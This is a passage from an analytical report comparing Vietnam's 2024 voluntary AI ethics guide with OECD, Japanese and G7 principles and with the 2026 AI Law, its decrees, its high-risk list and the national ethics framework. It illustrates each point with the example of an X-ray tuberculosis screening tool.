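| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | No | Yes (1.3) | Encouraged (action 7) |
| Helping people challenge an output | No | Yes (1.3) | No |
| Records of data and decisions | No | Yes (1.5) | Yes (action 1) |
| Independent outside testing | No | No | Yes (action 1) |
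| Incident reporting | No | No | Yes (actions 2 and 4) |
| Labelling AI-made content | No | No | Yes (action 7) |

The guide's provisions on stopping a system are good, and Vietnam benefited here from drawing on the older Japanese model. Japan had made controllability a principle in 2016, whereas the OECD added its text on overriding, repairing and retiring harmful systems only in 2024.

The guide's lack of a way to challenge an output is harder to justify. Suppose the X-ray tool misses a patient's TB. Under the guide, the company should be able to explain the result and should listen to stakeholders, but nobody has to tell the patient that software read the X-ray or how to dispute the result. Under the OECD principles, people adversely affected by a system should receive information that enables them to challenge its output. This idea predates 2024, since Digital Watch's *OECD Council adopts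 AI recommendations*, a summary of the original text, already mentions it. The OECD principle covers only information, though, and doesn't create a complaints office or guarantee a remedy.

The guide has only related advice on incidents, such as watching for unintended events when systems interact, giving emergency warnings and sharing information with providers. The G7 code goes further. It encourages developers to make it easier for outsiders to report problems, for example through rewards, to document the incidents they learn of, and to share information about incidents with other companies, governments, researchers and civil society. If the X-ray tool began to fail on one type of machine, the company could follow the guide by fixing the fault at the first hospital and telling no one else, whereas a report of the kind the G7 code encourages could warn every other hospital that uses the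 same type.

Labelling matters less for a tool that produces a score than for one that produces images or text. Where technically feasible, the G7 code calls for watermarks or similar methods that let people identify AI-made content, and for data showing which service or model created it. Vietnam's guide leaves labelling out. The ministry had named the G7 among its sources, and the code was more than seven months old when the guide came out, so the ministry probably had time to include it.

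The comparison with the G7 code is limited, however, because the code is for advanced AI systems. It covers risks such as help with building weapons and models that copy themselves, which have no bearing on an X-ray tool. A short guide that also covers student projects could reasonably omit much of this. The OECD principles are not restricted to advanced systems, so the guide's lack of advice on keeping records and challenging outputs is the more serious gap.

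Of the other organisations on the ministry's list, UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021 and then produced a method for assessing how ready a country is to apply it. ASEAN issued a common framework on AI governance shortly before the law school's February 2024 workshop.

### Australia's part and the December 2024 draft

The VNU law school ran a parallel project to write principles for responsible AI, and the ministry was one of its main partners. Australia supported the project through Aus4Innovation, a development programme to strengthen innovation in Vietnam.

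Australia's contribution to the June guide is unclear. *Further strengthening responsible AI in Vietnam*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a workshop that built on the ministry's recent guidelines "in collaboration with" the law school and Aus4Innovation. That phrase could mean that the partners helped with the guidelines or only with the workshop. The second reading seems more likely, because the guide's wording follows Japan's list and the project produced a separate draft.

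The researchers presented that draft on 12 December 2024. Bavutex reported five core values:

- putting people at the centre;
- sustainable development;
- inclusive development;
- respect for Vietnam's cultural, ethical, social and traditional values;
- responsible innovation that balances benefits and risks.

Seven principles were meant to put these values into practice. They cover robustness, safety and security; privacy and personal data; transparency and explainability; fairness; autonomy and self-determination; accountability; and a mechanism for handling feedback and complaints and providing adequate remedies.

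The draft would have filled two of the guide's gaps by restoring autonomy and adding a complaints principle, which went further than the OECD's by including a remedy. The patient whose TB the tool missed would have had somewhere to complain and a prospect of redress. But the draft no longer listed controllability, user support and cooperation between systems as separate principles, so developers would still have had reason to use the guide as well.

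Participants wanted a mechanism for putting the principles into practice. They also wanted the researchers to check the privacy principle against the draft Personal Data Protection Law, so that it would not overlap with the law or go beyond it. Bùi Thế Duy hoped the principles would soon be complete and in force. He asked the team to keep testing them and to write instructions for particular fields. The project had already studied education, health care and agriculture.

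It is unclear whether the law school's draft was ever issued on its own. Việt Nam News' *AI use must ensure safety, not cause harm to human life* (2026) reported that the ministry issued a national AI ethics framework by circular in March 2026, but it is also unclear how much of the draft went into that framework.

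## Which recommendations became law in 2026

There is little evidence that anyone used the guide between June 2024 and March 2026, when the AI Law took effect. Newspapers and law firms described the nine principles, and Kon Tum's science department posted the full text, but no clear example has emerged of a company or public body applying them. The nearest case is CSIRO's workshop, which built on the ministry's guidelines to discuss responsible AI. In December 2025, the chairman of the northern province of Cao Bằng approved a separate "trusted AI framework" for the province's own offices, as Duy Dũng reported in *Cao Bang issues a framework to manage officials and civil servants*. It is unclear whether the province drew on the guide.

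Some developers may have followed the guide without announcing it. By the end of 2025, however, the National Assembly had turned to binding rules.

### The legal steps

The first of these rules were in the AI chapter of the Law on Digital Technology Industry, No. 71/2025/QH15, which also covers semiconductors and digital assets. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The National Assembly had already passed the AI Law on 10 December 2025. Article 33 of the AI Law, in the government news service's English translation (VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), repealed the chapter from 1 March 2026, so the chapter was in force for only two months.

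The AI Law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, traces many of the law's concepts to the European Union's AI Act, so the binding rules follow a different foreign model from the guide.

Decree 142/2026/NĐ-CP, in force since 1 May 2026, adds detail on classification, labelling and incident reports. Decision 33/2026/QĐ-TTg, which took effect on 15 August 2026, lists the high-risk systems. There are 46, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026): 31 in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in health care and banking, and one in court proceedings. A system in one of these sectors is high-risk only if it fits a specific entry, and many entries cover only systems whose output decides a matter without meaningful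 human review, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

Penalties are not yet fully defined. Under Article 29 of the AI Law, violators face administrative or criminal penalties and must compensate for damage, but the article sets no amounts. On 4 November 2026 the government issued Decree 401/2026/NĐ-CP on violations in the digital technology industry, effective 22 December 2026. The maximum fine is 100 million dong for an individual and 200 million dong (less than US$10,000) for an organisation, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) lists AI violations among its keywords, which suggests that the decree covers some of them, but it is unclear how many breaches of the AI Law carry a fine. Decree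 330, the subject of Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 330* (2026), covers penalties for cybersecurity and data protection breaches.

### Who has the duties

The guide calls anyone who researches, develops or supplies AI a developer. The AI Law divides these people by what they do:

- A developer designs, trains, tests or tunes a system and directly controls its methods, training data or parameters.
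- A provider puts a system on the market or into use under its own name or brand, whoever built it.
- A deployer uses a system in professional, commercial or service work.
- A user interacts with a system directly or uses its output.
- An affected person is anyone whose rights, health, property or access to services the system affects.

By these definitions, a company that sells its own chatbot built on a licensed model is both a user and a developer under the guide. Under the AI Law it is the provider, because the chatbot carries its name. A distributor that sells a foreign system under the maker's brand is a developer under the guide but probably not a provider under the law.

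### How the principles match the law

The table gives the closest rule in the AI Law for each principle. Some of the matches are loose.

| Principle in the guide | Closest rule in the AI Law | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and innovation (6.1) | State support and encouragement (Articles 5, 20 and 25) | No general duty |
| Transparency (6.2) | Notice that people are dealing with AI; marks and labels on AI-made content (Article 11) | Any system that meets the article's conditions |
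| Controllability (6.3) | Human oversight (Articles 4, 7 and 14); assessment before use (Article 13) | Articles 4 and 7: all; Articles 13 and 14: high-risk |
| Safety (6.4) | Finding and fixing incidents (Article 12); risk management (Article 14) | Article 12: all; Article 14: high-risk |
| Security (6.5) | Keeping systems secure (Article 12) | All |
| Privacy (6.6) | Ban on unlawful use of data (Article 7) | All |
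| Rights and dignity (6.7) | Fairness and non-discrimination (Article 4); ban on exploiting vulnerable people (Article 7) | All |
| User support (6.8) | Public information and risk warnings (Article 14) | High-risk |
| Accountability (6.9) | Explaining the system to authorities (Articles 14 and 15) | All, with wider duties for high-risk |

In the guide, transparency mostly means checking inputs and outputs and explaining an analysis, whereas in Article 11 it means letting people know that AI is involved. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-made audio, images and video. Deployers must label realistic imitations of real people and events. Article 11 adds notice and labelling rules that the guide lacks, but it does not require anyone to explain why a tool flagged a particular X-ray.

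The ministry recommended that every developer assess systems before use, but the duty that became law covers far fewer systems. Article 13 requires a conformity assessment (a check against the law's requirements) only for high-risk systems. Certain listed high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside body, while providers of other high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves. Providers of systems that are not high-risk must classify them before use, which is a much smaller task than testing.

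The law goes further than the guide on incidents. Under Article 12, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities, while deployers and users must record and report it. Decree 142 requires a first report within 72 hours of confirming an emergency or loss of control, or within five working days for other serious incidents, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. A report on the remedy is due within 15 days. Reporting is not an admission of fault, which should make companies less reluctant to do it. However, the reports go to the state, and Article 8 does not include them in the information that the national AI portal publishes, so if a tool fails at one hospital, another hospital using it might not be told.

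Several recommendations stayed voluntary. Ordinary developers have no general duty to open their interfaces, standardise data formats or disclose licence and patent terms. Article 16 requires connections between parts of the national AI infrastructure, but only for shared facilities such as computing centres. The law also has no specific counterpart to the guide's advice on default settings, designs for elderly and disabled people, and dialogue with stakeholders.

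Article 4 makes fairness binding by requiring non-discrimination, but it sets no test. A company whose tool works less well for older patients still can't tell from the law how large a gap is acceptable. The law also gives patients no procedure for challenging a particular result, although handling complaints about AI is one of the state's tasks.

### Two differences in substance

The guide lets either people or other trustworthy AI systems intervene, for example by shutting down a faulty system. Article 4 instead requires that humans be able to oversee and intervene in all decisions and actions of AI systems, and Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that this is possible. A second program could still lawfully stop the X-ray tool, as long as staff can also switch it off. A program that prevented staff from doing so could breach Article 7, which prohibits obstructing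 or disabling human control.

The law requires less disclosure about algorithms than the guide recommends. The guide suggests that developers describe a system's algorithms to users. Under Articles 14 and 15, providers of high- and medium-risk systems have to explain how a system works only at the level of its functions, and do not have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or parameters. For the X-ray tool, a functional description might be that it compares patterns in the lungs with training images and produces a score. Under the guide the company should publish more, but the law does not require it, so a buyer who wants details of the algorithm should ask for them in the contract.

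Article 28 gives inspectors more access than users have by requiring organisations to hand over technical files, logs and training data during an inspection. Article 31 requires officials to keep business secrets confidential, including any source code and algorithms they receive.

### The ethics framework

The ministry also issued a new set of voluntary principles. Circular 05/2026/TT-BKHCN of March 2026 contains the National AI Ethics Framework, which has four principles:

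1. AI should be safe and reliable, and should not harm people's life, health, honour, dignity or mental well-being.
2. People who develop and use AI should respect human and citizens' rights and ensure fairness, transparency and non-discrimination.
3. AI should promote well-being, prosperity and sustainable development.
4. Research and use of AI should combine innovation with social responsibility.

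According to a summary by Viện kiểm sát nhân dân tối cao, the national prosecution office, under the third principle organisations should identify a system's public benefit and plan how to remedy negative effects before deployment. Designs should also suit Vietnam's social ethics and cultural identity, which is similar to the guide's list of national values. Under the fourth principle, organisations should promote open research and share knowledge, much as the guide's first principle recommends.

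Some of the circular's provisions are not compulsory, despite its legal form. Article 26 of the AI Law only encourages organisations and individuals to apply the framework, while Article 27 creates a responsibility to comply for AI used in state management and public services. The ministry will review the framework every three years, or sooner if technology, law or management practice changes significantly.

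The framework includes a self-assessment form where organisations mark each item as met, not met or not applicable. The form makes the framework easier to use than the guide, which has none, but the marks alone prove little. The X-ray company could mark fairness as met based on its overall results, even though its tool works less well for older patients. A hospital that receives the form should ask for the test results behind each mark.

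### How the law classifies the X-ray tool

Under the 2026 rules, the tool is most likely a low-risk system, because Decree 142 makes the Prime Minister's list decisive (decree text in Nam Dương, *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*). This is so even though Article 9 defines high-risk systems as those that can cause significant harm to life or health, and a missed case of TB can do both.

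The two health entries cover surgical robots and other automated machinery. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) describes them as systems that directly perform treatment without medical staff confirming each relevant change of settings. VGP's *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026) summarizes them more loosely, mentioning equipment "automatically controlled using AI", which a reader could take to include an X-ray machine. But the tool only scores images and doesn't treat anyone or control equipment.

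A medium-risk system is one that could confuse or manipulate people because they do not realise that AI is involved. The doctors know they are using AI, and Decree 142 makes an exception for systems that do not serve the public directly. The tool's classification could change if it began sending its own messages to patients, who might think a doctor had written them.

The low classification is open to criticism because a patient the system does not flag may not get a sputum test. Many entries for other sectors cover this kind of reliance on a machine, but the health entries cover only treatment. As a result, the AI Law does not require the company to run the trial that the guide recommends. Rules on medical products may require one separately, and Article 6 allows ministries to set stricter requirements for health care.

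The company is both developer and provider. Its main duties are to:

- classify the tool before use and answer for the accuracy of the classification;
- make clear to doctors that the results come from AI;
- mark AI-made images in a machine-readable way, which may include the coloured overlay on an X-ray;
- use patients' data lawfully;
- keep the tool safe and secure, and report and fix serious incidents;
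- explain the tool if authorities ask because of a suspected violation or an effect on someone's lawful rights.

The company does not have to notify the ministry of the classification or prepare a classification file. A short written explanation would still be sensible, because the company is legally responsible for classifying correctly.

The hospital, as the deployer, relies on the company's classification, keeps the tool safe during use, and must work with the company to reclassify the tool if a change creates new or higher risks. It must record and report incidents, and makes the first report itself if it cannot reach the company. Like the company, it answers to authorities when they suspect a violation or an effect on lawful rights.

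A single missed patient within the known error rate may not count as a serious incident, because the company expects some misses. The hospital and company would have a much clearer duty to report if an update left the old cut-off in place and several patients became severely ill as a result.

As a provincial hospital, it probably also provides a public service under Article 27. It would then have to comply with the ethics framework, and the people who make decisions would remain responsible for reviewing the tool's results. The article also requires an impact report from agencies whose systems significantly affect human rights, social equality or the public interest. It is unclear whether a hospital counts as an agency, but TB screening affects public health, so preparing a report is safer.

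If the Prime Minister later added diagnostic tools to the list, the company would need a conformity assessment, risk management, technical files and logs. Under Article 29, the hospital would have to compensate a harmed patient even if everyone had followed the rules, with exceptions such as force majeure. The hospital could then seek repayment from the company. Currently, the patient would have to rely on ordinary civil law.

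### Deadlines for systems already in use

Under Article 35, health, education and finance systems that were operating before 1 March 2026 have until 1 September 2027 to comply, and those in other fields have until 1 March 2027. They may keep running until then, but the authorities can suspend one that risks serious harm. If the hospital began using the X-ray tool before March 2026, it and the company have until September 2027; otherwise, their duties already apply.

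Listed high-risk systems already in operation by 15 August 2026 have the same two deadlines, depending on the field. Those that start operating within the following six months have until 1 March 2027, even in health care, so a new surgical robot could face an earlier deadline than one already in use.

Relying on the later dates is risky for two reasons. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) reads the labelling rules as applying from 1 May 2026 with no grace period. Viet An Law reports that organisations with older systems had to submit a transition plan through the national portal by the end of June 2026. But the portal had not opened by 5 June and there was no formal alternative, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). A company that could not file on time should keep evidence that it tried.

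### Whether the decision is still in force

The decision is probably still formally in effect. It has no expiry date, and neither Article 33 of the AI Law nor the circular on the ethics framework includes it among the texts being replaced. The tracker Digital Policy Alert lists it as adopted and shows no repeal.

A private tracker can miss a withdrawal, so that evidence is not conclusive. Vietnam's legal databases and the ministry's lists of expired documents are better places to check, but the lists mainly cover binding legal documents. The decision was never one, so its absence from the lists would not prove that it is still in force.

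Whether the decision is in force matters less than it would for a binding rule, because companies may follow the guide either way. Where the guide differs from the AI Law, they have to follow the law. A contract that attaches Version 1.0 of the guide would bind the supplier whatever the decision's status.
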